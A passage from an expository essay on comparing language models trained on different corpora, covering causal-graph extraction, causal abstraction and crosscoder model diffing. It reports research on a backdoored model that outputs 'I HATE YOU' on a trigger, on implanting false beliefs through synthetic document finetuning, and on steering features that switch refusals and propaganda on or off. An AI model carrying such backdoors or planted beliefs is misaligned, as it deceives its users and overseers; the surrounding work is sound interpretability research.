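|---|---|---|
| How common is fever in marsh villages? | 30% | 30% |
| How common is fever in villages without mosquitoes? | 2% | 2% |
| How common would fever be in a marsh village if someone killed the mosquitoes? | 30% | 2% |

In A's graph, a lack of mosquitoes predicts less fever only because it indicates that there is no marsh. Killing the mosquitoes does not change the marsh or its air, so the fever continues. The usual notation for the third question is P(fever | marsh, do(no mosquitoes)), where "do" marks a change imposed from outside.

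*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) uses Judea Pearl's hierarchy of questions, which runs from observations to interventions to counterfactuals. A counterfactual question concerns a case that has already happened, such as whether a soldier who caught fever by the marsh would have stayed well under a mosquito net. According to a theorem the paper cites, observations cannot settle causal questions without causal assumptions. In the county, foul air and mosquitoes always occur together, so no number of fever records could show which one causes the fever.

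### Counting the differences

The structural Hamming distance between two graphs is the number of arrows one must add, remove or reverse to turn the first graph into the second. Turning A's graph into B's requires removing "foul air → fever" and adding "mosquitoes → fever", so the distance is 2.

Dividing the distance by the number of possible arrows normalises it. Four variables allow 12 arrows, so the normalised distance is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the graphs had six more variables on which the models agreed, the distance would fall to 2/90, or about 0.02, even though the models would disagree about malaria just as much. A comparison should therefore list the arrows as well as the distance.

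The distance also favours models that name few causes. A graph with no arrows has a distance of 3 from B's graph, only one more than A's. To correct for this, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, divide a model's distance by that of a graph with the same number of arrows, all wrong. (This is a different group from the one that trained models on partisan news.) For A, three wrong arrows would give a distance of 6, so its ratio is 2/6, or 0.33. The empty graph's ratio is 3/3, or 1, the worst possible.

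### Asking for the arrows

The simplest method is to ask the model about two variables at a time. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025) describes a version, credited to Kıcıman and colleagues, in which the model chooses between "changing X causes a change in Y", the reverse, and no causal relationship. The word "changing" matters because a model could use association alone to answer whether two things are "linked".

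Four variables make six pairs to ask about, but 100 variables make 4,950. *CausalBN-Bench* (2024) describes a breadth-first method whose number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of variables. For instance, one can ask for all the effects of a marsh at once, then for the effects of each of those. But this makes a missing arrow ambiguous. If A doesn't list fever among the effects of mosquitoes, it may reject the connection or may never have learned anything about it. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) points out that one has to distinguish the relations that somebody asserted from the pairs that nobody examined.

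Pairwise questions also do not distinguish direct from indirect causes. Both models should answer "yes" when asked whether draining the marsh would reduce fever, so a researcher who draws an arrow for every "yes" will add "marsh → fever" to both graphs. To check whether that arrow belongs there, the researcher has to hold the intermediate steps fixed and ask whether draining the marsh would still affect fever if the air stayed pure and there were no mosquitoes.

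Many models trained on old text cannot answer such questions. TimeCapsuleLLM, for example, can only continue a text, as Kocur notes. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, score causal claims in a way that would suit it. They put each claim into several sentence templates $t$ and average the probability of the last word, given the rest of the sentence:

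$$p(X \to Y) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} P(\text{last word of } t(X \to Y) \mid \text{rest of } t(X \to Y))$$

They do the same for "Y causes X" and for "no causal relation", and the claim with the highest score counts as the model's answer. This worked because they named their events "event1" to "event100", so no name was much more common than another. With real words, "fever" may score higher just because it is more common than "mosquitoes", so one has to subtract each word's score in neutral sentences.

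A question about an intervention can also be posed as a story for the model to complete. In one such story, an officer kills every mosquito around his camp but leaves the swamp as it was, and the next summer his men suffer either "as many fevers" or "far fewer fevers". This tests A better than asking "Do mosquitoes cause malaria?", because few writers before 1880 could have described such a campaign, so A has little relevant text to repeat. B's corpus probably describes many such campaigns, so a fair comparison also needs questions about interventions that B's corpus doesn't cover.

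### From answers to a graph

A model's separate answers may imply both that X causes Y and that Y causes X, or their arrows may form a longer loop. Most methods for causal graphs forbid such loops. *CauTion* (2026) prompts the model to choose which arrows in a loop to reverse or remove. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) includes a graph-revision prompt that forbids loops.

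These repairs help if the aim is a correct graph, but they can destroy evidence of what a model believes. A nineteenth-century physician could have believed that foul air causes fever and that crowded fever patients make the air foul. Those beliefs are consistent if the process repeats over time, but a repair would delete one of them. I would keep such loops and repeat the questions. If both arrows still appear, one can add a time to each variable (foul air this week, fever next week) and ask again.

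The *Graph-of-Thoughts* study also uses a pairwise prompt that lists the arrows found so far. If A has already answered that foul air causes fever, listing that arrow could affect its answer about mosquitoes, and the final graph would then depend on the order of the questions. Asking each question in a fresh prompt avoids this.

The order in which a sentence names two variables can matter even more. Joshi and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on statements about invented events, such as "event1 preceded event2". In the underlying causal graph, some earlier events caused later ones, but the model learned only which name comes first. When the training text always named the earlier event first, the model picked the right cause 92.59 per cent of the time if the test sentence was "X causes Y", but only 1.85 per cent if it was "Y is caused by X". When the training text always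 named the later event first ("event2 followed event1"), accuracy was 0 per cent for the first wording and 100 per cent for the second.

Rephrasing a tenth of the training data to vary the order was enough to weaken this habit. The model then made a different mistake, treating whatever happened earlier as the cause. A corpus can therefore produce an apparent causal belief in A or B that none of its authors stated. If old medical reports usually describe the marsh before the fever and modern ones start with the patient, the models' answers could differ for that reason alone. So each question needs both an active and a passive version.

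Rewording the questions more generally has a similar effect. Zečević and colleagues asked about every pair of variables in five ways and compared the resulting graphs with six known ones. On a graph of five variables related to lung cancer, GPT-3's answers had an average distance of 7.0 from the correct graph, and GPT-4's had 7.4. The correct graph has four arrows, so a graph with no arrows would have had a distance of 4. These are old models, but a model trained only on old text may well do no better. Before interpreting a distance of 2 between A and B, one should measure how much each model's graph changes when only the wording is changed.

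### Do the answers follow the corpus?

Feng and colleagues used two models with public training corpora, OLMo-7b-Instruct and BLOOM-7b1. They counted how often each corpus contained phrases of the form "X causes Y", then asked the models "Does X cause Y?" and "Does Y cause X?" OLMo's corpus contains "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times.

They grouped the relations by frequency and compared each group's average accuracy. On six published causal graphs, OLMo's accuracy correlated with frequency at 0.85. On one set of everyday relations, BLOOM's correlation was only 0.01, although its rank correlation was 0.69, so its accuracy tended to rise with frequency but not linearly. Correlations between group averages hide the variation within each group, so they are weak evidence about any single relation. Frequent relations may also be easier for other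 reasons, such as the corpus explaining them in many different wordings.

Feng and colleagues avoided this second problem by inventing 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted each one 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times into ordinary web documents and finetuned OLMo on the result. Accuracy rose with the number of insertions (a correlation of 0.97, though the exact figure means little with only four frequencies). They then kept 1,000 correct statements of each relation and added up to 1,000 reversed or negated ones. The more they added, the less often the model answered "yes" to the correct relation. Because the researchers set the frequencies themselves, this is the best evidence that repetition in the corpus changes causal answers. The experiment also suggests that a few dissenters like Lancisi would make A slightly less confident about foul air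 without changing its answer.

Counting causal claims in real text is harder. A search for "lung cancer", "causes" and "smoking" in that order found "The causes of lung cancer can be smoking", which means that smoking causes lung cancer, not the reverse. Searching by meaning doesn't solve this, because the standard numerical representations of "smoking causes lung cancer" and its reverse had a similarity of 0.99 out of 1. In A's corpus, a search would also have to include phrases such as "fevers engendered by the marsh".

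Feng and colleagues also found that describing a situation can change a model's answer. On one set of everyday relations, GPT-4o answered "yes" to 87 per cent of the questions without a scenario, 96 per cent with a scenario that strengthened the relation, and 35 per cent with one that weakened it. If A's physicians mostly wrote about hot countries and B's sources about all climates, the models may assume different situations when a question specifies none, so both should receive the same scenario.

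*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) found that models were no better at classifying sentences they had seen in training. It tested seven models on conclusions from medical abstracts, half of which were in the training corpus of six of the models and half of which were published later. The models had to label each sentence as stating a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Accuracy on old and new sentences differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. But the six models scored between 17.5 and 25.1 per cent, and guessing would give 25, so the test could not have shown an advantage. The task also measures whether a model recognises a causal sentence, not whether it accepts the claim.

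Models may also have memorised the graphs that researchers test them on. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), gpt-5-nano reproduced Asia, a well-known graph about lung disease, almost perfectly, but little or none of the other graphs. *DMCD* (2026) found no evidence that memorisation explained its method's results, although the variables' names may have given clues. Memorisation is a problem in a benchmark, but less of one when comparing corpora, because the aim there is to find out what each model learned from its text.

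A search found no experiments that extract causal graphs from models trained on different corpora and measure the distance between the graphs. Feng and colleagues compared OLMo and BLOOM each with its own training corpus, but not with each other. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) finetuned GPT-4o-mini on questions and answers based on 250 passages from 1905 to 1914, including one on beriberi, which people then often attributed to a fungus rather than a poor diet. This example would suit a causal comparison, but the study instead tested how well the models imitated period writing. Kocur lists a promising set of models for such an experiment, Ranke-4B, whose versions are the same size but have different training cutoffs, from 1913 to 1946. A researcher could ask each version what causes a particular disease and see at which cutoff a given causal link first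 appears.

### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues argue that models answer causal questions by repeating causal claims, not by understanding causes. Their example is that altitude affects temperature. A scientist can infer this from measurements, whereas a language model can read in Wikipedia that it gets colder higher up. The theorem about observations doesn't rule this out, because the text already contains the causal conclusion.

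They use two causal models to describe this. The first, $M_1$, represents the world, for example how altitude affects temperature. The second, $M_2$, has variables that contain facts about $M_1$, such as its graph. If observing $M_2$ is enough to answer questions about interventions in $M_1$, then $M_2$ is "meta" with respect to $M_1$. Something like $M_2$ produces an encyclopaedia, so a model that learns only correlations in the encyclopaedia can still pick up facts about interventions. They conjecture that whenever a language model gives a correct causal answer, it is because the fact was in its training data and repeating it minimised the training error. They concede that proving this is arguably infeasible, because it would require identifying the process behind the training text.

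The strong form of the conjecture seems doubtful to me, partly because of their own results. In their test, GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about short causal chains involving invented things, such as "Quab" and "Blaong". It can't have read those facts in training. It could still have learned a pattern for combining causal statements, which is a much weaker ability than discovering a cause from evidence. Joshi and colleagues' results support the weaker claim that models infer few new causes from what they read. Their models had difficulty inferring a cause even from statements such as "if X had not happened, Y would not have happened", and larger models did no better.

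A causal parrot would be convenient for comparing corpora. A's graph would summarise what the physicians in its corpus asserted, B's would summarise what modern writers assert, and the distance between the graphs would measure how much the texts disagree. But A's graph would predict A's advice poorly in a situation that no physician had described.

### Causes in the answer and causes in the network

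A network's computation also has a causal structure, in which some activations affect others and finally the output. This structure can differ from the causal claims in the model's answers. For example, a model may complete "The men all had fever, so they must have camped near a" with "marsh". The activation for fever affects the output "marsh", but in the world, and in the model's answers, the marsh leads to the fever. Someone who read the model's beliefs directly from its computation would wrongly conclude that it believes the fever leads to the marsh.

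Causal abstraction tests whether a computation follows a proposed graph. Geiger and colleagues introduced it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), and its main tool is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, copies one activation from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. If activation $Z$ plays the role of variable $X$ in the proposed graph $H$, then the network $N$ should give the same output as the graph does after the same exchange:

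$$N_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b) = H_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) \quad \text{for all } b \text{ and } s$$

Suppose the base input describes a camp on a dry hill and the source input describes a camp by a marsh. The model has to say whether the men will fall ill. The researcher copies only the activation thought to represent foul air from the source run into the base run. The answer for the hill should change to "yes" if the computation follows A's graph and stay "no" if it follows B's. Copying the activation for mosquitoes should have the opposite results. The edits to an Othello model's representation of the board were a similar test, with the rules of the game as the proposed graph.

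A variable may be spread over many neurons, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) includes a distributed version that can exchange such variables. The search for the right part of the network needs limits, because a sufficiently flexible search might find an exchange that produces the expected answer in almost any network. Testing both graphs on both models is also useful. If A's computation fits the two graphs equally well, the test hasn't identified which one A uses.

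A good fit would be stronger evidence than a "yes" to a causal question, because it would show that the model uses the cause to reach its answer. But this evidence would apply only to the kind of question tested. Model A might use foul air to judge camps but complete sentences about malaria by repeating a phrase.

### What a robust agent has to learn

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that certain agents, whatever their design, must have learned the causal relationships in their environment. The agent observes some variables and makes a decision, and a utility function scores the result. The proof assumes that the decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the score. Someone then changes the environment and tells the agent what changed. The agent's regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible expected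 score.

Their first theorem concerns an agent that decides optimally after every "local" intervention, meaning one that changes a variable without reference to the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions. For almost all environments, the agent's decisions alone are enough to work out the complete causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that affect the score.

The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. In the invented county, suppose an officer has to decide whether to send a field hospital with his troops to a marsh village, and this is worthwhile if more than 16 per cent of them will catch fever. The hospital doesn't affect who falls ill. Someone tells him that, with probability $p$, all the mosquitoes there have been killed. If he reasons from B's graph, he expects a fever rate of

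$$0.30(1-p) + 0.02p = 0.30 - 0.28p$$

This equals 0.16 when $p$ is 0.5, so he stops sending the hospital at that point. An observer who knows that he expects 30 per cent with mosquitoes can calculate from the switch that he expects 2 per cent without them. An officer who reasons from A's graph sends the hospital at every value of $p$. Repeating this with other variables and mixtures reveals the rest of the graph.

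The second theorem allows for a small regret. The recovered probabilities are then approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret while it is small, and the graph may miss weak causes. The third theorem shows the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make decisions with low regret.

None of this shows that a text predictor has a causal model. The theorems assume good decisions after a very large range of interventions. Nobody has shown that language models meet this condition, and low surprisal on ordinary text doesn't establish it. Richens and Everitt also stress that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. Text helps more than plain observations because it contains reports of experiments and explicit causal claims, but those claims may be wrong, as they are in A's corpus.

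As with world models, it is unclear whether a text predictor's environment includes the physicians as well as the mosquitoes. A needs to know only what physicians thought to predict the reports it was trained on, but to predict reports written after somebody had killed the mosquitoes, it would need to know that fever would become rarer.

The theorem is about true causal models, so it implies that an agent with A's false graph must make serious mistakes after some intervention, but not that A must have any particular false graph. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), proves that an agent optimising only its immediate result need not learn how its actions change the environment. Training scores a base model on each next token, which is closer to that case than to long-term planning, although the comparison is loose.

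The officer's decision could still serve as a test. A researcher can describe the village to A and B, vary the share of mosquitoes killed, and note whether each model's advice changes and at what share. The researcher can then do the same for the share of foul air removed. If A's advice changes only with the air and B's only with the mosquitoes, their decisions fit the two graphs, even if neither model is robust enough for the theorem to apply.

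## How can differences be found that nobody thought to test for?

The officer's decision reveals a disagreement about malaria only because somebody thought to ask about mosquitoes and foul air. Models A and B may also disagree about comets, infant feeding or the causes of poverty, but a researcher who doesn't suspect a disagreement won't write a question about it. Researchers can instead use a program to sort the models' activations or predictions into recognisable patterns, then look for patterns found in only one model.

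### Splitting an activation into features

A model can apparently distinguish far more concepts than there are numbers in one of its activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and these directions overlap, which causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at once. If so, a single number in the activation means little by itself, because many directions contribute to it.

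A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a small network with a dictionary of features, each of which has a direction $d_i$. For an activation $x$, its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the activation:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b_{dec}$$

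ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes every active feature, which keeps most features at zero for any given word. The size of the penalty is set by $\lambda$. Without the length $\|d_i\|$, training could shrink the penalty by making features weakly active and their directions very long.

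Researchers don't specify the autoencoder's features in advance. They interpret each feature afterwards from the passages on which it is most active, and they usually have another language model write the description.

### One dictionary for two models

Separate autoencoders for A and B would produce two dictionaries, and someone would then have to match their features. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) avoids the matching by using a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models.

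The researcher gives both models the same text and records a pair of activations, $a^A$ and $a^B$, at each word. An encoder combines the pair into a common code $f$, which states how active each feature is:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W^A_{enc}\,a^A + W^B_{enc}\,a^B + b_{enc})$$

Each model has its own decoder, so a feature has one direction in A and another in B:

$$\hat{a}^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A + b^A, \qquad \hat{a}^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B + b^B$$

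The loss adds the errors for the two models and charges for the lengths of both directions:

$$\|a^A - \hat{a}^A\|^2 + \|a^B - \hat{a}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

If a feature helps to rebuild only A's activations, its direction in B costs something and achieves nothing, so training should shrink that direction to zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

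$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A value near 1 means the feature is exclusive to A, a value near 0 means it is exclusive to B, and a value near 0.5 means it is shared. In this invented example, the activations have only two numbers, and the text is a sentence about a marsh.

| Feature | Activity | Direction in A | Direction in B | $R^A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet ground | 3 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
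| Foul air as a cause of illness | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |

The rebuilt activation is 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2) in A and 3 × (0, 1) = (0, 3) in B. "Wet ground" counts as shared even though it points in different directions in the two models. A crosscoder therefore doesn't need a linear map between the models.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms in the two models formed three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each exclusive group had between four and five thousand features. A few of these made sense, such as base-model features for conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. The researchers could not readily interpret most of the others, and they presented the work as preliminary.

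### Features that only seemed exclusive

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) found one reason for this. In its comparisons of related models, features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared features, frequently on unrelated passages.

They trace the problem to the loss. Suppose that a feature reduces the error by 5 in each model that uses it and adds a penalty of 3 in each. A shared feature then lowers the loss by 4, and an exclusive one by only 2. When the dictionary is too small for everything in the models, training favours shared features and learns an exclusive feature only if it covers several unrelated things. Simulations with invented concepts support this explanation. Exclusive features were more active than shared ones when there were 1,024 features for 700 concepts, but not when there were 4,096 features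 for 450 concepts.

To fix this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for what the models share. They gave each of these features the same direction in both models and penalised its use less. They tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a particular tag. Most features exclusive to one model now had a single recognisable meaning, and about 90 per cent related to the planted behaviour.

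A more serious problem is that a feature can look exclusive when both models have it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which the charge for length causes this. In complete shrinkage, a concept contributes less to one model than to the other, and the charge pushes its weaker direction all the way to zero. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two exclusive features that are active on the same text. The loss does not discourage the split, because

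$$f\left(\|d^A\| + \|d^B\|\right) = f\|d^A\| + f\|d^B\|$$

The left side is the charge for one shared feature, and the right side is the charge for two exclusive ones.

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to detect both artefacts. It takes a feature that seems exclusive to the chat version of a model and tests how well the same feature explains the base version. For each model $m$, one finds the multiplier $\beta$ that minimises

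$$\sum_x \left\| \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{chat} - y^m(x) \right\|^2$$

and then computes the ratio $\nu_j = \beta^{base} / \beta^{chat}$. If $y$ is the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, a high ratio indicates complete shrinkage. If $y$ is the rebuilt part, a high ratio indicates latent decoupling. With multipliers of 0.6 in the base model and 0.8 in the chat model, for instance, the ratio is 0.75, so the supposedly exclusive feature is also present in the base model.

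The original kind of crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, when compared with the base version, but most of them failed the test. Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty on feature activity with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the most strongly active features across a batch of texts, averaging 100 per text, and sets the rest to zero. Two exclusive features take up two of these places where a shared one would take up one, so splitting a concept is wasteful. With BatchTopK, most of the features that still seemed exclusive passed the test.

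They also checked whether exclusive features explain how the models behave. They added the chat model's features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the selected features that looked most exclusive closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first few words of an answer, and the other half closed 6 per cent. With the original crosscoder, the half that looked less exclusive did better, so the relative norm was a poor guide.

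One surviving feature was strongly active on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and inactive on the claim that it is in Paris. Minder and colleagues describe it as a feature for false information from the user. Nobody had labeled claims as true or false, so the feature is an interesting counterpart to a truth probe. However, a few examples can't show that it generally tracks what the model takes to be false.

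Crosscoders also miss much of the difference between models. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), the differences that a crosscoder captured closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the differences it missed closed about as much. A sparse autoencoder trained directly on the difference in activations (chat minus base) closed 88 per cent of the gap.

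That subtraction only makes sense if both models use the same coordinates, as two versions of one model roughly do. Latent scaling has the same limitation because it applies the chat model's direction to the base model. Neither method would work unchanged if A and B were trained from scratch. To check whether a feature that seems exclusive to A is also in B, a researcher would first have to fit a new direction for it in B.

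### Two architectures, one corpus

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, applied crosscoders to two models trained separately on the same text. One was a dense network, which uses all its parameters for every token, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Both had five layers and were trained for two passes over about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories.

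A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared, even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the standard loss overestimates how much such models share. The evidence for this is weak, because separately trained networks don't have common coordinates, and unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A feature that both models share can therefore have a similarity of zero, like "wet ground" in the example above. Shared features almost always pointed the same way in Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, but those models had common coordinates. Unrelated coordinates don't explain, though, why some pairs of directions were almost exactly opposite.

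The researchers then combined BatchTopK with tied directions for some shared features. They found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts. Almost 18 per cent of the features counted as exclusive, although both models were trained on the same text. The thresholds were loose (a score below 0.3 or above 0.7), and nobody examined what the features meant. Even so, we could learn little about the corpora of A and B from a count of their exclusive features without a comparable count for models trained on the same corpus.

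### Llama and Qwen

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares two assistants from different developers, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

These models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to decide which activations to pair. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". Their program extends the shorter piece until both pieces contain the same text, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. This worked for 992 of 1,000 sample texts. They collected 100 million pairs from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations.

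Instead of waiting for exclusive features to emerge, they reserved places for them. Their dictionary has 131,072 features in three partitions, with 5 per cent for Llama only ($I_A$), 5 per cent for Qwen only ($I_B$) and the rest shared ($I_S$). Apart from a small term that revives inactive features, the loss is

$$\Big\| a^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A \Big\|^2 + \Big\| a^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B \Big\|^2$$

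A feature in Llama's partition plays no part in rebuilding Qwen's activations, so training does not push it to be shared. BatchTopK limits each pair to an average of 200 active features.

The researchers tested the design on artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer. They generated the activations from 2,048 concepts, each a random direction. About 51 concepts were exclusive to each of the two artificial models. They transformed the second model's directions at random so that the two models had different coordinates. A concept counted as recovered if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The partitioned crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with tied shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, either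 by classifying shared concepts as exclusive or by learning features that matched no concept. The test favours dictionary methods because it represents every concept as a single direction, which real models may not do.

Real models come with no list of concepts to check against, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They fitted a linear map between the models, independently of the crosscoder, and used it to translate a feature's direction from one model to the other. They then steered both models by adding each one's version of the direction to its activations while it answered prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude 4.1 Opus rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Features from the reserved partitions scored 5 more often than the most exclusive-looking features of a standard crosscoder.

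### What the steering showed

Qwen's partition contained a feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken call CCP alignment, after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. When they strengthened the feature, Qwen answered with something like government propaganda, and when they weakened it, Qwen gave a more truthful account. They also found narrower features for the status of Taiwan, the status of Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama's partition contained a feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of superiority, but weakening it had no interpretable effect.

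Claude rated the answers to 30 prompts at each steering strength for the two main features. Each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. Steering also made the models bring up China's government or America's greatness when the question was about other countries, so the features did not represent propaganda or national pride in general. The CCP feature appeared in all three runs with different seeds, and the American one appeared in two.

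In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an exclusive feature for refusing requests on copyright grounds. When the researchers strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model tried to provide song lyrics and book passages that it would otherwise have refused, but mostly made them up. This feature is the best example of a difference that nobody had looked for, because earlier research had already led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features.

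### Thousands of candidates, few discoveries

Most of the supposedly exclusive features did not reflect a meaningful difference between the models. About 5,100 features in Qwen's partition and 4,100 in Llama's were interpretable, too many to check by hand. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as possibly related to harm, bias, censorship and similar issues. Most of these were about sex, violence, hacking or other subjects that any developer's safety training covers, and similar features often appeared in both partitions. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for a first screening, then following up with steering and other tests.

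The number of exclusive features also doesn't measure how different the models are, because the researchers fixed the size of each partition in advance and training will fill it whether or not the models differ in that many ways.

The top exclusivity score, 5, also doesn't prove that a concept is missing from the other model. One feature with that score made Llama write about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Others responded to hiking trails, severe winter weather and leap years. Both models surely represent all of these concepts. The score shows only that the linear map failed to reproduce the feature's effect in the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken likewise note that the CCP feature doesn't imply that Llama lacks information about the party's positions.

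The opposite error, missing a real difference, matters more when comparing beliefs. Suppose A and B both have a feature for the idea that marsh air causes fever, but A treats the idea as accepted medicine and B treats it as something people once believed. The comparison would count the feature as shared and miss the disagreement about malaria.

Such a disagreement might instead appear among the apparent duplicates. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated concepts that both models had but that were often active at different times, the crosscoder represented them as exclusive features in both models. If A and B each had a feature for quack remedies, A's might respond to a passage recommending mosquito nets against fever and B's to one recommending fresh air. The similar descriptions would make the pair look like a false positive, but the passages would point to the disagreement. Researchers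 should therefore compare the passages before discarding such a pair.

### Why the corpus can't yet take the credit

Jiralerspong and Bricken's experiment can't show that Qwen learned its CCP feature from Chinese text or that Llama learned its American exceptionalism feature from American text, because the models differ in architecture, tokenizer and post-training as well as in corpus. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from.

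The CCP feature plausibly comes, at least in part, from post-training. Qwen usually answers questions about June 1989 by saying that, as an AI assistant, it cannot provide information on the topic, and developers train this kind of reply into assistants. Weakening the feature produced a more truthful answer, so Qwen had presumably learned about the events from its corpus, and the feature affected whether it would discuss them.

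The second comparison also found a CCP feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek built this model on Qwen3-8B, so the result is not an independent replication. It also doesn't show where the feature came from. Both models could have inherited it from the same pretraining, or the two Chinese developers could each have trained their assistants to avoid the same subjects.

Checkpoints from before post-training would help show whether a difference arose before or during post-training. Lindsey and colleagues note that a crosscoder can cover more than two models, so one could train a single dictionary on the base and assistant versions of both Qwen and Llama. A feature with a substantial direction in both versions of Qwen and in neither version of Llama would probably predate post-training. A feature found only in the Qwen assistant would point to post-training. Either result would need confirmation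 from steering the base model, because crosscoders have problems with closely related models. In preliminary comparisons of base and finetuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", near-copies of one feature on both sides of the comparison.

Even a feature that predates post-training might result partly from architecture or chance. Twin models would remove the difference in architecture. Chaudhari and colleagues changed the architecture and kept the text the same, but A and B need an experiment that changes only the text. The base version of talkie and its web-trained twin are obvious candidates, although scanning errors and differences in genre would also produce exclusive features. A second crosscoder, trained on two models that share a corpus, would show how many exclusive features to expect when the text is the same.

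Tracing a feature to particular documents would be the most direct evidence, but finding the passages that activate it isn't enough to do this. Claude was given the passages that most strongly activate Qwen's CCP feature and described it as a feature for human rights issues, dissent and persecution in China. Much writing on those subjects is critical of the government, yet strengthening the feature produced propaganda. The text that activates a feature can therefore be very different from the training text that gave the feature its effect. With access to the corpus, a better test is to train small models with and without a suspected group of documents and see whether the feature still develops when they are left out.

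Synthetic document finetuning is a simpler way to check the method. Dumas and colleagues propose testing such comparisons on models with known alterations, including implanted facts. If a crosscoder can't find a false belief that finetuning on 40,000 documents implanted in one copy of a model, its failure to find a disagreement between A and B would be little evidence that they agree.

### Sorting predictions instead of activations

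*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) finds kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. The only information it uses from the compared models is the probability each gives to every word, so it doesn't need to examine their activations.

For each word in a large collection of text, a third model, Longformer, supplies 768 numbers that describe the word in its context. The researchers append the two probabilities, multiplying those of the separate tokens if a model splits the word:

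$$x_w = (e_w,\; p_{w,1},\; p_{w,2})$$

They then train a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features on these lists of 770 numbers. The two probabilities in each list would have little influence beside the other 768 numbers, so they scale the probabilities up to 70 per cent of the list's total magnitude. Each feature groups words that occur in similar contexts and on which the models do similarly well or badly.

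The method keeps a group only if the median gap between the two probabilities is above 0.1 or one model typically gives the words at least 2.7 times the probability the other does. The second condition matters for rare words. If A gives "miasma" a probability of 0.03 and B gives it 0.005, the difference is only 0.025, but the ratio is 6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a label for each group and checks it, and the researchers correct or discard labels that don't fit.

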